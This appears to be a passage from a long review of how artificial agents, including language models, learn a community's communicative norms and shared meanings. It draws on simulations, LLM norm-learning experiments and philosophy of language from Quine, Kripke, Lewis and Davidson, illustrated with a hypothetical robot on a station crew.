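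Rovatsos and colleagues want agents to apply these expectations to anyone in the same role. Otherwise, a message would only be a signal that triggers a particular reaction in a particular agent. Roles could therefore supply the layer that Hawkins and colleagues left out of their simulations, between individual partners and the whole community.

Because meaning depends on experience, every encounter can change it slightly. In one constructed example, agents' partners accepted 30 of 100 requests, refused the other 70, and carried out 27 of the 30 they had accepted, so an acceptance leads to action 90% of the time. One more refusal leaves that figure unchanged, but one more broken promise lowers it to 27/31, or 87%. A newcomer that says "I'll do it" and then doesn't makes the phrase a little less reliable for everyone who observes it.

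Few experiments have studied how agents learn roles. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Communicating Agents*, Rovatsos, Fischer and Weiss (2004) had ten agents bargain over links between their websites. The agents started with the same six frames, or conversation patterns, such as a request followed by acceptance, confirmation and action, and learned when to use each one. On average they did better than agents that simply passed requests to one another, though the weakest agents did about equally well under both systems. The only roles were the agent that started a conversation and the agent that replied.

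Fischer, Rovatsos and Weiss (2005), in *Acquiring and Adapting Probabilistic Models of Agent Conversation*, propose a way for agents to build the frames themselves, but report no experiment with it. An agent measures how much the message sequences it has observed differ, groups similar ones, and turns each group into a frame. It then adds each new conversation it observes to an existing frame or starts a new one, whichever gives the tidier grouping.

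Indirect requests connect roles to the problem of the loose panel. A restaurant customer who asks "Could I have some water?" wants water, and the waiter knows this because customers conventionally order that way. *Toward Hybrid Relational-Normative Models of Robot Cognition* (Wen, 2021) describes a method for learning such politeness norms together with the roles that activate them. The method gives each norm an interval instead of a single probability, so a robot can represent how uncertain it still is. At the time, Wen was still building the learned norms into a robot's software and had not yet assessed how well robots would use them. None of this work shows an agent joining a group and learning that the same sentence is a request from one member and a remark from another.

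Rovatsos and colleagues also anticipate the objection that counting consequences leaves out the normative side of communication. Suppose a lazy crew fastens a panel after only three in ten of the supervisor's remarks. These counts would lead the robot to think the remark is mostly just information. But if the supervisor complains the other seven times, the remark is a request that the fitters are failing to honour. The robot can learn this only if it treats the complaints as evidence of what the fitters ought to have done.

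### Norms as what a community enforces

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast developed the view that a group's norms are the standards its members enforce, by reproof, exclusion or other sanctions. The crew's norms may therefore include habits that nobody has written down, but not handbook rules that nobody enforces.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, ask what an AI system would learn by watching the Awá people of Brazil make arrows. The men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing them. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, shooting most of their game with shotguns. They smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, which does not seem to improve the arrows, and they use only dark feathers. A system that looked for the steps that make an arrow work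 might leave out the smoking and the choice of feather color. But one man uses bright feathers and makes much longer arrows, and the others mock him. He is also the only man who doesn't socialize with the rest of the village. This treatment is the best evidence that the usual practices are norms.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. Such rules can still mean a great deal to the people who follow them. They may also help a group survive, because they give members more chances to see whether others are willing to enforce rules.

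The argument rests on a simulation of groups of 100 members. In each interaction, one member is the potential victim of a rule-breaker and another is a bystander. The rule-breaker obeys if the bystander is someone who punishes violations. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the rule-breaker obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing. Members do not know how many others punish, so they estimate the share as

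p = α ÷ (α + β)

where α and β start as prior values and go up by one with each punisher or non-punisher they meet. Leaving aside the small cost of signalling that one is a punisher, membership pays only if p is above one half.

Suppose a false rumour leaves a member with α = 2 and β = 4, so that p is 1/3, although 90% of the group actually punish. Ten more interactions, nine of them with punishers, would raise p to 11/16, enough to make staying worthwhile. The member would risk a loss in all ten interactions if they all concerned important rules, but in only one if the other nine concerned silly rules.

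In the simulations, groups with many silly rules recovered better from unfounded loss of confidence, as long as the rules were not too burdensome. They also broke up faster when there really were too few punishers. When signalling was more burdensome, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) applies the same idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

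A newcomer could use silly rules in the same way to judge how strictly a crew enforces its standards. But the newcomer would also have to discover the rules, whereas the simulated members knew every rule from the start and had to learn only how many others would enforce them.

### Recognizing a sanction

To learn rules from sanctions, an agent has to know when a sanction has occurred. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) give the example of car horns in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Drivers honk both to reproach one another and to warn of danger, so a driver may feel punished by a honk that was only a warning. A learner that misinterprets the community's messages may therefore also misinterpret the responses meant to correct it.

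Vinitsky and colleagues avoid this problem in their model by specifying which events are sanctions and letting every agent know. One agent can punish another with a beam, and all agents receive a record of who could have punished whom, what the situation looked like, and whether they did. Each agent trains a classifier to predict which behaviour the group will punish, and has a built-in motive to punish that behaviour too. In two tasks that tempted agents to let others do the work, groups of these agents developed norms that increased their rewards. The norms grew out of chance patterns early in training, so they were not necessarily the best available.

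In this record, every unused chance to punish counts as approval. This could badly mislead a robot on a crew, because a fitter who says nothing may be busy or may not have noticed the breach. Fitters may also excuse a breach because of the offender's role. If nobody objects when visitors walk past a barrier, a robot that ignores roles may conclude that it can do the same.

### A debate with a hidden norm

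In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), including Hadfield, tested whether language models can learn a norm when the only sanction is a refusal to talk. The community was two agents running OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, and the newcomer ran Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The three agents discussed 50 difficult multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test. Hearing the others' reasoning made the newcomer's answers more accurate, so it had something to gain from being accepted.

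The community always followed a norm that the newcomer did not know, such as including an arrow symbol in every message. The procedure for each question was:

1. All three agents write an initial answer with their reasoning.
2. If the newcomer's latest message follows the norm, the other two share their reasoning with it. If not, they reply "No response."
3. The newcomer revises its answer, and the exchange repeats for three rounds.

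In some rounds the newcomer only watched the other two. It always watched at the start of the first debate, watched less often as the questions went on, and took part every time by the last debate.

The 48 norms were deliberately silly so that a model could not know them from its training and would have to learn them from the community. Thirty-eight required things such as a smiley face, fewer than 30 words or a greeting at the start. The other ten used invented words. For example, the newcomer might have to write "drendal" instead of "and", or begin every message with "gramblix".

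With nothing but a memory of its last ten debates, the newcomer largely failed to follow the norms, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. A version powered by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also failed. Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate step that edited the newcomer's message before it was sent. They tried four designs:

- **Direct Edit** rewrites the message to match the way the community talks in earlier transcripts.
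- **Infer + Edit** first describes the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to follow it.
- **Contrastive** compares the community's messages with newcomer messages that received no useful reply, and revises its description as evidence comes in.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps a record of what the newcomer believes the norm is and what each member seems to believe, then combines them.

The modules improved compliance considerably, but their instructions also gave the model information that the memory-only newcomer lacked. The instructions for the Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules stated that there was a hidden norm and suggested looking for required words, symbols or formatting. The memory-only newcomer's instructions encouraged it to re-establish dialogue if others avoided discussion, but did not mention a norm. The comparison therefore shows that this newcomer did not look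 for a norm unprompted, which is a weakness in an agent joining a community, but does not establish whether it would have failed if told to look.

Compliance varied greatly with the type of norm. Averaged over modules and models, the rates were:

| What the norm required | Messages that complied |
|---|---|
| Adding a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
| Adding an invented word, or putting something at the beginning or end | About 45% |
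| Using a word at least a certain number of times | 42% |
| Controlling the whole message | 32% |
| Replacing an ordinary word with an invented one | 30% |
| Using a word an exact number of times | 17% |

A separate list of results for individual norms gives somewhat different figures. For example, compliance with the check-mark norm is 79% in one place and 55% in the other. The ranking is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

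A low score may also mean that a model had difficulty following a norm rather than learning it. A model that knows it must never write "and" can easily write it by mistake. Even Gemma 4 31B, the best of the models used in the modules, complied with exact-count norms only 28% of the time, although its overall average was 69%. Qwen3 8B averaged 36% overall and GPT-5 nano 35%.

Other differences are harder to explain by task difficulty. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when that was the norm. With the Contrastive module, it followed a norm requiring a star symbol 79% of the time and never followed one requiring a star emoji. A learner that had learned the general idea of a required opening or symbol should not perform so differently on nearly identical norms.

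Direct Edit had the best overall average, at 61%, although it never stated the norm. Infer + Edit depended most on its model, ranging from 6% with Qwen3 8B to 63% with Gemma 4 31B, probably because an error in describing the norm carries into every message edited to fit that description. More elaborate reasoning about other minds hardly helped. Across six norms, the Theory of Mind module using Qwen3 8B complied 20.0% of the time, and 21.1% when it also estimated what members thought of the newcomer. This difference is negligible given how much results varied between norms.

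Wynn and colleagues also checked whether the balance between watching and taking part affected the results. They compared their usual schedule, which moved the newcomer into the debate quickly at first, with one that did so at a steady rate. The main findings were the same. Both schedules went from watching to taking part, so the comparison cannot show whether a newcomer learns more from watching or from taking part.

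### Copying habits along with norms

Members of a community also have personal habits that nobody enforces. In another experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members quirks, such as using the word "side" or a star symbol, in addition to the norm they all followed. The newcomer would receive the same replies whether or not it copied these quirks, and copying them anyway is called over-imitation.

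Models that followed the norm better generally over-imitated more, and many models copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module's description of it also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which give more weight to sanctions, over-imitated somewhat less than the others.

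Some of this copying followed from the instructions. In Direct Edit, the model was asked to make its message consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, which included the quirks. In the other three modules, it was asked for the norm itself, so its failure to separate the norm from the quirks is harder to attribute to the instructions.

Suppose the fitters answer a radio message only if it includes a panel number, and one fitter also likes to say "cheers". The robot does not know which of the two a message needs to get an answer.

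| The robot's message includes | The crew's response |
|---|---|
| A panel number and "cheers" | An answer |
| "Cheers" only | Silence |
| A panel number only | An answer |

The first row fits three possible norms: give the number, say "cheers", or do both. The second shows that "cheers" alone is not the requirement, and the third shows that the number is enough. A robot that copies everything will only ever see the first row, and because it gets an answer each time, it has no reason to try leaving anything out. To learn more, it has to risk getting no answer or find messages by members who left something out.

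When copying a habit has no drawback, leaving it out may not be worth the risk. An unnecessary "cheers" does no harm, whereas omitting a required panel number gets the robot cut off. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a drawback by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a 14-line sonnet or explaining their reasoning in at least 12 numbered steps. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit.

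Accuracy and compliance both fell steeply with nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, previously the best model, they fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying the quirks and ran out of room for the answer and the norm. The longer quirks may also have made the norm harder to notice, since a sonnet is much more conspicuous than an arrow symbol.

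They compare these results with research on children, who also copy unnecessary actions, often because they take the actions to be norms. Preschoolers are selective, though, and copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside. The models did not show this selectivity.

A child who watches an adult do something can often see which actions the task requires, and drop the others if they become too burdensome. In the debates, however, the norm was as irrelevant to the exam question as the quirks were, and only the community's refusals distinguished the norm from the quirks. A newcomer that dropped every useless element to save words would have dropped the norm too. The experiment with children would be a closer comparison if they had to learn which of several pointless actions a group enforced.

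Wynn and colleagues used one small model as the newcomer, one set of exam questions, and norms about the surface wording of messages. The reported averages for the modules come from three models, none among the strongest of late 2026. The paper describes its results as a gap in the abilities of current language models generally, but they can't establish how other models would do.

The norms also concerned what the newcomer wrote, not how it interpreted what others wrote. In the module's description, members used the lightning bolt to mark paragraphs, although the norm only required including it. A newcomer following that description could have had all its messages answered and still been wrong about what the symbol was for.

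## Whether successful coordination shows a shared interpretation

A newcomer that puts a lightning bolt in every message may get all the answers it needs and still be wrong about what the symbol is for. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what such a case shows. Some hold that agents that reliably coordinate share all the meaning there is, because a word's meaning is just how people use it and respond to it. Others hold that agents can coordinate for years while interpreting messages differently, and that nobody notices because the coordination succeeds.

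Much of the research on artificial agents assumes that successful coordination shows a shared interpretation. Atencia and Schorlemmer's agents, for example, strengthened any match between terms that helped both sides reach the end of a conversation. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) traces this assumption through work on machines, people and mixed groups, then tests it with a simulation.

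### A game in separate rooms

Each game has a sender and a receiver in different rooms. The sender sees either red or green and sends a signal. The receiver gets the signal but cannot see the colour, and then opens or closes a switch. Each colour has one right action, and both agents gain a point if the receiver picks it and lose a point if not. The sender never finds out what the receiver did, and neither agent knows which action goes with which colour, so all they observe in common is the signal and the reward. Kondylidis and colleagues chose this arrangement as an extreme case of agents that perceive the world differently, as people and machines may.

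The agents start without any signals and invent them as needed. Each agent both sends and receives signals, and it keeps two records for every signal: the reward it has earned by sending the signal for each colour, and the reward it has earned by taking each action on receiving it. It tends to repeat whatever has earned the most. Nothing connects the two records, so an agent can send a signal in one sense and respond to it in another.

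Suppose that red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it, and that agents A and B have settled on the following habits.

| Signal | A sends it for | B responds by | B sends it for | A responds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bip" | Red | Opening | Green | Closing |
| "bop" | Green | Closing | Red | Opening |

Every game between them succeeds. But if A received its own "bip", it would close the switch, which is wrong for red.

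Kondylidis and colleagues used the reward to measure coordination. To measure understanding, they compared the receiver's action with what the sender would have done on receiving its own signal, and counted the sender's intent as met if the two matched. They ran each experiment 1,000 times, with 10,000 games before and 10,000 after a change in who played whom.

| Agents at first | Change | Share of maximum reward, before and after | Intent met, before and after |
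|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A third agent joins | 100%, 80% | 49%, 70% |
| Three, all playing one another | A fourth agent joins | 99%, 99% | 98%, 99% |
| Three, two of which never play each other | Those two start to play | 99%, 71% | 50%, 69% |

The 49% is an average of two extremes. In about 40% of the two-agent runs, the sender's intent was met in nearly every game, and in another 40% it was met in almost none. Both kinds of pair earned full rewards, so the rewards didn't show whether the sender's intent was being met.

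A short derivation explains why a third agent makes such a difference. Let s be the code an agent sends in and r the code it responds to. A and B succeed in both directions if

s_A = r_B and s_B = r_A

and these equations allow s_A and s_B to differ. If both also play with C, then C must respond correctly to each of them, so

s_A = r_C = s_B

and all the codes become the same. In the third experiment, A and C played only with B. Both therefore learned to send what B responded to and to respond to what B sent, but nothing made those two codes match. When Kondylidis and colleagues repeated this experiment with four agents in two groups, members of the same group used signals more alike than members of different groups did, although they had never played each other. They still failed once they met, because each spoke in the way the other spoke and not in the way the other understood.

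Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that shared interpretations require at least three agents, all able to play one another. They found the same with three colours and three actions, and with unequal rewards. They suggest that one such trio is enough in a larger community, because anyone who coordinates with a member of the trio can be assumed to share its code. The derivation depends on C responding to a signal in the same way whoever sends it. A learner with a separate lexicon for each partner, like the one in Hawkins and colleagues' model, could respond to A's "bip" in one way and B's in another, so three agents would not guarantee a shared interpretation.

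The failure to recover after the change is weaker evidence. By the time the newcomer arrived, the agents had stopped exploring at random and were choosing by totals built up over thousands of successful games. More flexible agents might have recovered.

A defender of the first view could also argue that neither agent misunderstood the other. When A sent "bip" for red, B took the right action. The pair are like two neighbours who each speak their own language and understand the other's. A also had no information about which action suited red, so it could not have intended a particular action that B missed.

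But suppose that A assumes B uses "bip" as it does. A has learned that closing the switch on "bip" earns a reward, and it takes "bip" to mean red, so it concludes that closing the switch is right for red. If A were alone in a room where it could both see the colour and operate the switch, it would choose wrongly every time. The difference between A and B is therefore real and would show in their behaviour, though not in any game they have played. The first view is plausible only if "reliable coordination" covers what agents would do in other circumstances as well as what they have done so far.

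### Translations that fit all behaviour

The philosopher W. V. Quine, writing in 1960, went further and asked whether meanings could differ even if no behaviour ever would. He imagined a linguist studying a people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". Quine's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The linguist has only behaviour to go on, including what speakers would agree to in any situation.
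2. Speakers who agree to "Gavagai?" whenever a rabbit is in view might be using the word for rabbits, for brief stages in the life of a rabbit, or for undetached parts of rabbits. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of one.
3. Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" does not help either, because the linguist must first translate "the same". If the local phrase means "the same", the answers suggest rabbits. If it means "stages of the same animal", the very same answers suggest stages.
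4. Two translation manuals can therefore fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other.
5. There is nothing apart from those dispositions for a manual to be right about.

Quine concludes that there is no fact about which manual is correct, because there is nothing for a manual to get right beyond the speakers' dispositions. On his account, then, the rabbit example does not show that perfect coordination can hide a difference in meaning. This is the best support for the first view, but it applies only to agents that would behave alike in every possible situation, and A and B would not.

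The main reply rejects step 5. Noam Chomsky holds that speakers have an inner knowledge of language that their behaviour reflects only imperfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idiolects* gives one reason to believe this: people sometimes lose the ability to speak or understand a language and later regain it almost at once, without relearning it, so something must have survived in between. Quine anticipated this reply, arguing that even if a bilingual's way of matching sentences is stored in the nerves, another bilingual could match them differently and speak both languages in the same way.

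Designers can inspect the internal workings of artificial agents, as Kondylidis and colleagues did. But they looked for what the sender would have done, which is still a disposition. An internal difference that could never affect behaviour would not matter to a crew.

### Rules that fit every use so far

A crew never sees all of a learner's dispositions, only a limited number of its actions. Saul Kripke built a sceptical argument on this limit in a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains, the argument starts with someone who has never added a number as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that this person has always used "plus" for a different operation, quus:

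x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

If so, the person ought to answer "5" when asked for 68 + 57. The suggestion is absurd, but the sceptic asks which fact about the person makes it false, and rejects the obvious candidates:

1. Past answers fit plus and quus equally well.
2. Dispositions to answer are finite too, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and a disposition fixes what someone will answer, not what they ought to answer.
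3. A mental instruction, such as "put two heaps of marbles together and count them", only moves the problem. The sceptic can ask whether "count" meant counting or something that resembles counting for small heaps.

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about a person settles whether they mean plus, and asks instead when people are entitled to say that they do. He answers that people may say it of Jones if Jones's answers agree with theirs in enough cases. This comes very close to the first view, since it makes agreement in use the only justification anyone has for talking about shared meaning.

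Simon Blackburn objects that a community's dispositions are finite as well. A whole crew that has agreed on every sum so far could be following either rule. Wright (1984) likewise holds that the community ultimately does no better than a lone speaker as far as objective meaning is concerned. So agreement may entitle a crew to say that a newcomer means what they mean, but it does not guarantee that they will agree about the next case.

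David Lewis's theory of convention offers a solution, though he had to amend it first. In his account, a group uses a language if its members, by convention, try to say only what is true in that language and expect the same of others. In *Meaning Without Use*, Lewis (1992) considers a problem raised by Stephen Schiffer. Almost all the sentences of a language are too long for anyone to say, so two languages could give the same meanings to every sentence people use but very different meanings to the rest, and the convention would fit both.

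Lewis's solution is extrapolation. Use fixes the meanings of the sentences people say, those meanings fix the rules, and the rules fix the meanings of all other sentences. Kripke's sceptic will object that many sets of rules fit the same sentences. Lewis replies that some rules are straight and others bent, and that to extrapolate is to continue by straight rules. One bent grammar is English plus the rule that any sentence containing "cabbage" more than forty times means that God is great. People easily recognize this grammar as bent. But Lewis cannot define a straight rule as one that is simple to state in our language, because he has used straightness to explain what a language is.

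This is a good answer to what a crew's words mean, but it is less reassuring about what a learner will do. Lewis thinks that straight extrapolation would give the right meanings even if people had a bent grammar in their brains. By that standard, a robot with a bent rule misinterprets the crew's language, but it will still act on that rule. There is also little reason to expect a neural network to find the same rules natural as people do. Kondylidis and colleagues mention shortcut learning, in which a system performs well in training for the wrong reasons and then fails on new cases.

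### Understanding without a language in common

In Richard Brinsley Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, Mrs Malaprop boasts of her "nice derangement of epitaphs", and her listeners understand that she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Davidson's *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* uses such cases to distinguish a prior theory from a passing theory. The hearer's prior theory is how the hearer is prepared to interpret the speaker before she speaks, and the passing theory is how the hearer interprets her when she does. The speaker's prior theory is what she believes the hearer's prior theory to be, and her passing theory is the one she intends the hearer to use.

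| What "epitaph" means | Mrs Malaprop | Her listener |
|---|---|---|
| Prior theory | Epithet | Epitaph |
| Passing theory | Epithet | Epithet |

Davidson argues as follows:

1. On the usual account, people communicate by means of a system of meanings that they share and have learned in advance.
2. To understand each other on a given occasion, they need only agree in their passing theories.
3. They share the passing theory, but they can't have learned it in advance, since it may include a use that the speaker has only just made up.
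4. They have their prior theories in advance but generally don't share them. A hearer has a different one for each speaker.
5. So nothing that people bring to a conversation is both shared and learned in advance in the way the usual account requires.

Davidson concludes that there is "no such thing as a language", if a language is what many philosophers and linguists have taken it to be.

If Davidson is right, one successful exchange shows only that a newcomer and a member reached the same interpretation that time. They may have started from quite different expectations and got there by quick thinking. A long run of successes shows more, and Davidson suggests that how often two people reach the same interpretation could measure how similar their languages are.

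The usual reply, from Ian Hacking and others, is that malapropisms are oddities. A listener can work out what Mrs Malaprop means only by knowing the conventional meaning of "epithet" and noticing that the word sounds like "epitaph". So conventions of the kind Lewis described would still explain why ordinary communication succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on Davidson's behalf that hearers must use judgement in ordinary cases too, if only to check that the expected meaning makes sense. If someone says that a man's new wife is "at least half his age", the hearer will probably take this to mean half his age or less, but if they say it of his newly adopted daughter, it more likely means half his age or more.

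Both sides are partly right, and an observer who sees only that a hearer understood can't tell how much the hearer relied on convention and how much on judgement. Written messages leave less room for improvising. If a fitter writes "Horse moved to bay two" in the log and goes home, the night shift can't see the fitter's face or ask what "horse" means.

### Sixty loose panels

Suppose the robot on the space station has learned to treat the supervisor's reports of loose panels as jobs. Over several months the supervisor reports sixty panels. Each time, the robot tightens the bolts, as a fitter would have done, and the panel stops moving. But the fitters take the report as a request to stop the panel moving, while the robot takes it as a request to tighten the bolts. Nobody has seen a difference because all sixty panels had loose bolts.

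The sixty-first panel is loose because its bracket has cracked. A fitter would strap the panel down and replace the bracket. The robot checks the bolts, finds them tight and goes back to laying cable.

The robot would have had a perfect score if the illustrative measure of convergence had covered only the first sixty cases. Lewis's distinction wouldn't have helped the crew either, because both rules are straight. He hoped that all straight rules that fit what people say would agree everywhere, because people say many varied things. The sixty panels lacked that variety because they all had the same fault.

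Several observations could have revealed the difference earlier:

| Observation | Fitter | Robot | Reveals the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another panel with loose bolts | Tightens them | Tightens them | No |
| A panel that moves although its bolts are tight | Straps it down | Leaves it | Yes |
| On an inspection round, a panel with loose bolts that is wedged firmly in place | Does not report it as loose | Reports it as loose | Yes |
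| The question "How will you know when you've finished?" | "It will have stopped moving" | "The bolts will be tight" | Yes |

The robot could also have corrected itself by watching a fitter deal with a cracked bracket. The question in the last row doesn't require an unusual panel, so the supervisor could have asked it on the first day, but sixty successes gave the supervisor no reason to.

### Tests that go beyond success

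A drill with a cracked bracket tests the learner in a new situation, but newness alone is not enough, since a sixty-first panel with loose bolts would also be new. The tester has to think of another interpretation the learner might have and find a case where it would lead to a different action. A learner that passes has ruled out that interpretation, but Kripke's sceptic can always think of more. A learner may also fail for another reason, such as knowing that the panel should stop moving but not how to use a strap.

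Testing with new partners exposed the crossed codes in the simulation. It is also the natural way to check for private codes from self-play, which outsiders don't know, and for quirks mistaken for norms, which other members may not share. It would not have helped with the sixty panels, where any fitter would have seen the robot do the right thing. New partners can also make up for a learner's mistakes, as Mrs Malaprop's listeners did for hers, so the test is stricter if the partners can't adapt or if the tester records how much they adapted.

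When the robot goes on an inspection round, it swaps roles, because it now has to send a message that it has previously only received. Kondylidis and colleagues' measure of intent is a version of this test, and they could calculate it without making the agents swap. The test can expose a difference in interpretation in ordinary situations, as it would have with "bip". But people understand many words they would never choose, so a robot that says "trestle" and fetches the right object when someone asks for "the horse" has not misinterpreted anything. The correct use of a sentence may also depend on the role. For example, a fitter who tells the supervisor that panel four is loose is not giving the supervisor a job. An agent that passes the test by being consistent in both roles can still be wrong in a situation that neither role has yet presented.

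A tester can ask what follows from a message, for example, "If the bolts turn out to be tight, is the job done?" Such questions can cover cases that nobody wants to stage, such as a fire. But the tester has to interpret the answers too, which was Quine's point about "the same". A robot might also give the right answer and then not act on it, so the tester should check at least some answers against what the robot does.

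### How much evidence is enough

For some purposes, a record of success is all a crew needs. Suppose that the robot will keep the same role and the same partners, and that unusual panels will turn up as often as before. If each report has an independent chance p of bringing out a difference, then the chance that n reports in a row bring out none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 100, sixty successes in a row would happen 55% of the time, so a run of sixty is poor evidence that the robot's interpretation matches the crew's. Three hundred in a row would happen only 5% of the time, so after that many the crew can be fairly confident that the robot will go wrong on fewer than one report in a hundred. If a mistake means only that a fitter has to come back to a panel, that is probably enough, whatever rule the robot is following.

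A record of successful coordination settles very little if one mistake could let the air out of the station. Three hundred ordinary reports may not include a cracked bracket on an outer panel, so the crew needs to test that case with drills and questions. A robot that is about to join another crew or train newcomers needs to succeed with new partners and in both roles. A longer record with its old partners would not substitute for this, because pairs with crossed codes also had perfect records.

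A robot could pass every test anyone thought of and perhaps still be thinking of rabbit stages when the crew is thinking of rabbits. Quine would deny that any difference remained, though Chomsky might disagree. The crew can leave the question open, since neither answer would change how the robot handles a loose panel.

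## Whether the learner or the community does the adapting

Suppose a new robot and its crew interpret 75% of messages alike in the robot's first week and 90% six months later. Agreement could have risen because the robot learned the crew's interpretations, because the crew picked up some of the robot's, or both. The crew might, for example, have started to treat "Panel four is loose" as mere information and wait for an explicit order.

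Most accounts keep the community fixed. In Cope and McBurney's work, a new agent replaces one member while the others carry on as before, and Smith and colleagues' learners assume that everyone else already knows the one correct lexicon. Other accounts let both sides change. In Steels's language games, speaker and listener update their scores by the same rules, and Hawkins and colleagues' agents all revise their expectations of one another. The language then changes while the learner is learning it, partly because of the learner.

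Members can also adapt to a newcomer without changing the language it has to learn, which changes only when members speak or interpret messages differently among themselves. Speakers lengthen their descriptions for a new partner, and a mediator simplifies the situation for a learner. A fitter who says "the trestle" to the robot and "the horse" to everyone else is accommodating the robot, but the crew's language stays the same.

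### What happens when both sides move

Suppose the crew calls a panel loose if it shifts by 10 millimetres when pushed, while the robot calls it loose at 2 millimetres. Let x be the robot's standard and y the crew's. After each exchange, both move part of the way towards each other:

x′ = x + a(y − x)

y′ = y + b(x − y)

Here a is the fraction of the gap by which the robot moves, and b is the fraction by which the crew moves. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the new gap:

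y′ − x′ = (1 − a − b)(y − x)

| Robot's move (a) | Crew's move (b) | Gap after one, two and three exchanges (mm) | Where they settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4, 2, 1 | 10 mm |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6, 0.32, 0.06 | 7 mm |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −6.4, 5.1, −4.1 | 6 mm |
| 1 | 1 | −8, 8, −8 | Never |

When the crew moves a little as well, the gap between their standards closes much faster than when only the robot moves. But if each side moves by 0.9 of the gap, they pass each other every time, and agreement takes longer than if the crew hadn't moved. If each side moves the whole way, they swap standards after every exchange and never agree.

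When they do settle, they settle at (bx + ay) ÷ (a + b), where x and y are the starting standards. This is closer to the starting standard of the side that adapts less. Fast agreement can therefore have drawbacks. A crew that has moved to 7 millimetres will report panels it used to pass, and its old logs will use "loose" differently from how it uses the word now.

The number of newcomers and existing members also affects who does more of the adapting. Suppose there are ten fitters, and the robot and every fitter are equally ready to adapt to whoever they are talking to. In each exchange, one party raises its standard by as much as the other lowers its own, so the total stays the same. Everyone drifts towards the average of the eleven starting standards, which is 102 ÷ 11, or about 9.3 millimetres. The robot moves by 7.3 millimetres and the crew by only 0.7. If five such robots joined at once,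 the average would be 7.3 millimetres.

When both sides adapt, they can settle on a standard between their own, but a word like "horse" has to mean either the trestle or the drum, so they are more likely to swap meanings. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, report behaviour in language models that would cause such swaps. Their agents played a game in which two players each choose a name, gaining 100 points if the names match and losing 50 if they don't. When the only names were Q and M, an agent running Llama 3.1 that failed to match in its first game switched to its partner's name at least 95% of the time. If the same two agents played again immediately, both would usually switch and fail to match again.

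In a third game, the two agents would do better, matching just over half the time, because a slight preference for one name is enough to break the cycle. At the rates Ashery and colleagues give, one agent would now choose M 55% of the time and the other 85%.

Lian (2025), in *Emergence of linguistic universals in neural agents via artificial language learning*, trained neural networks on small artificial languages and then had them communicate in pairs, with 50 pairs for each combination of languages. A sentence about Tom chasing Jerry could name either of them first, and an optional marker could show which one was being chased. One agent in each pair started with a neutral language, which used each order half the time. When its partner strongly preferred one order, the pair usually settled on that order, and did so faster than pairs without a strong preference.

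Lian then paired agents with opposite preferences and removed the practice sessions in which each agent listened to itself. The pairs still communicated successfully, but the agents could hardly understand their own messages. In many pairs, the agents had settled on opposite word orders, each using the one its partner understood, like the crossed codes in Kondylidis and colleagues' simulation. Regular practice with their own messages prevented this. Lian also ran groups of up to 20 agents, but all of them started with the same language, so only the pairs show agents adapting to a different one.

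### Newcomers in online communities

Online forums record how newcomers write from their first post to their last. In *No Country for Old Members* (2013), Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, West and colleagues followed members of two large beer-review communities while each community's language was changing. SNAP's *Web data*, a Stanford collection, has about 1.6 million reviews by 33,000 users of one of these communities, BeerAdvocate.

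*Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of research on language and society, explains that members first adopted the community's language and later stopped adapting. They typically stopped about a third of the way through their time on the site, according to a lexicographer's summary of the study, *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*. Members who stayed longer therefore generally adapted for longer. Before they stopped, members also introduced new terms. Afterwards they kept the terms of their own generation while the community's language continued to change.

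Both accounts of adaptation are therefore partly right about these sites. Newcomers adapted to the community's language, but that language also changed, largely because of newer members. A learner on such a site has no single way of writing to imitate, since members who joined in different years write differently. If it imitates the longest-serving members, it may learn expressions that the rest have dropped.

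The study can't show why members stop adapting. Losing interest in the site could lead them both to ignore new expressions and to leave sooner. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues could predict from members' early language how long they would stay, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The study also covers only what people wrote, and a member who never adopts a new term may still understand it.

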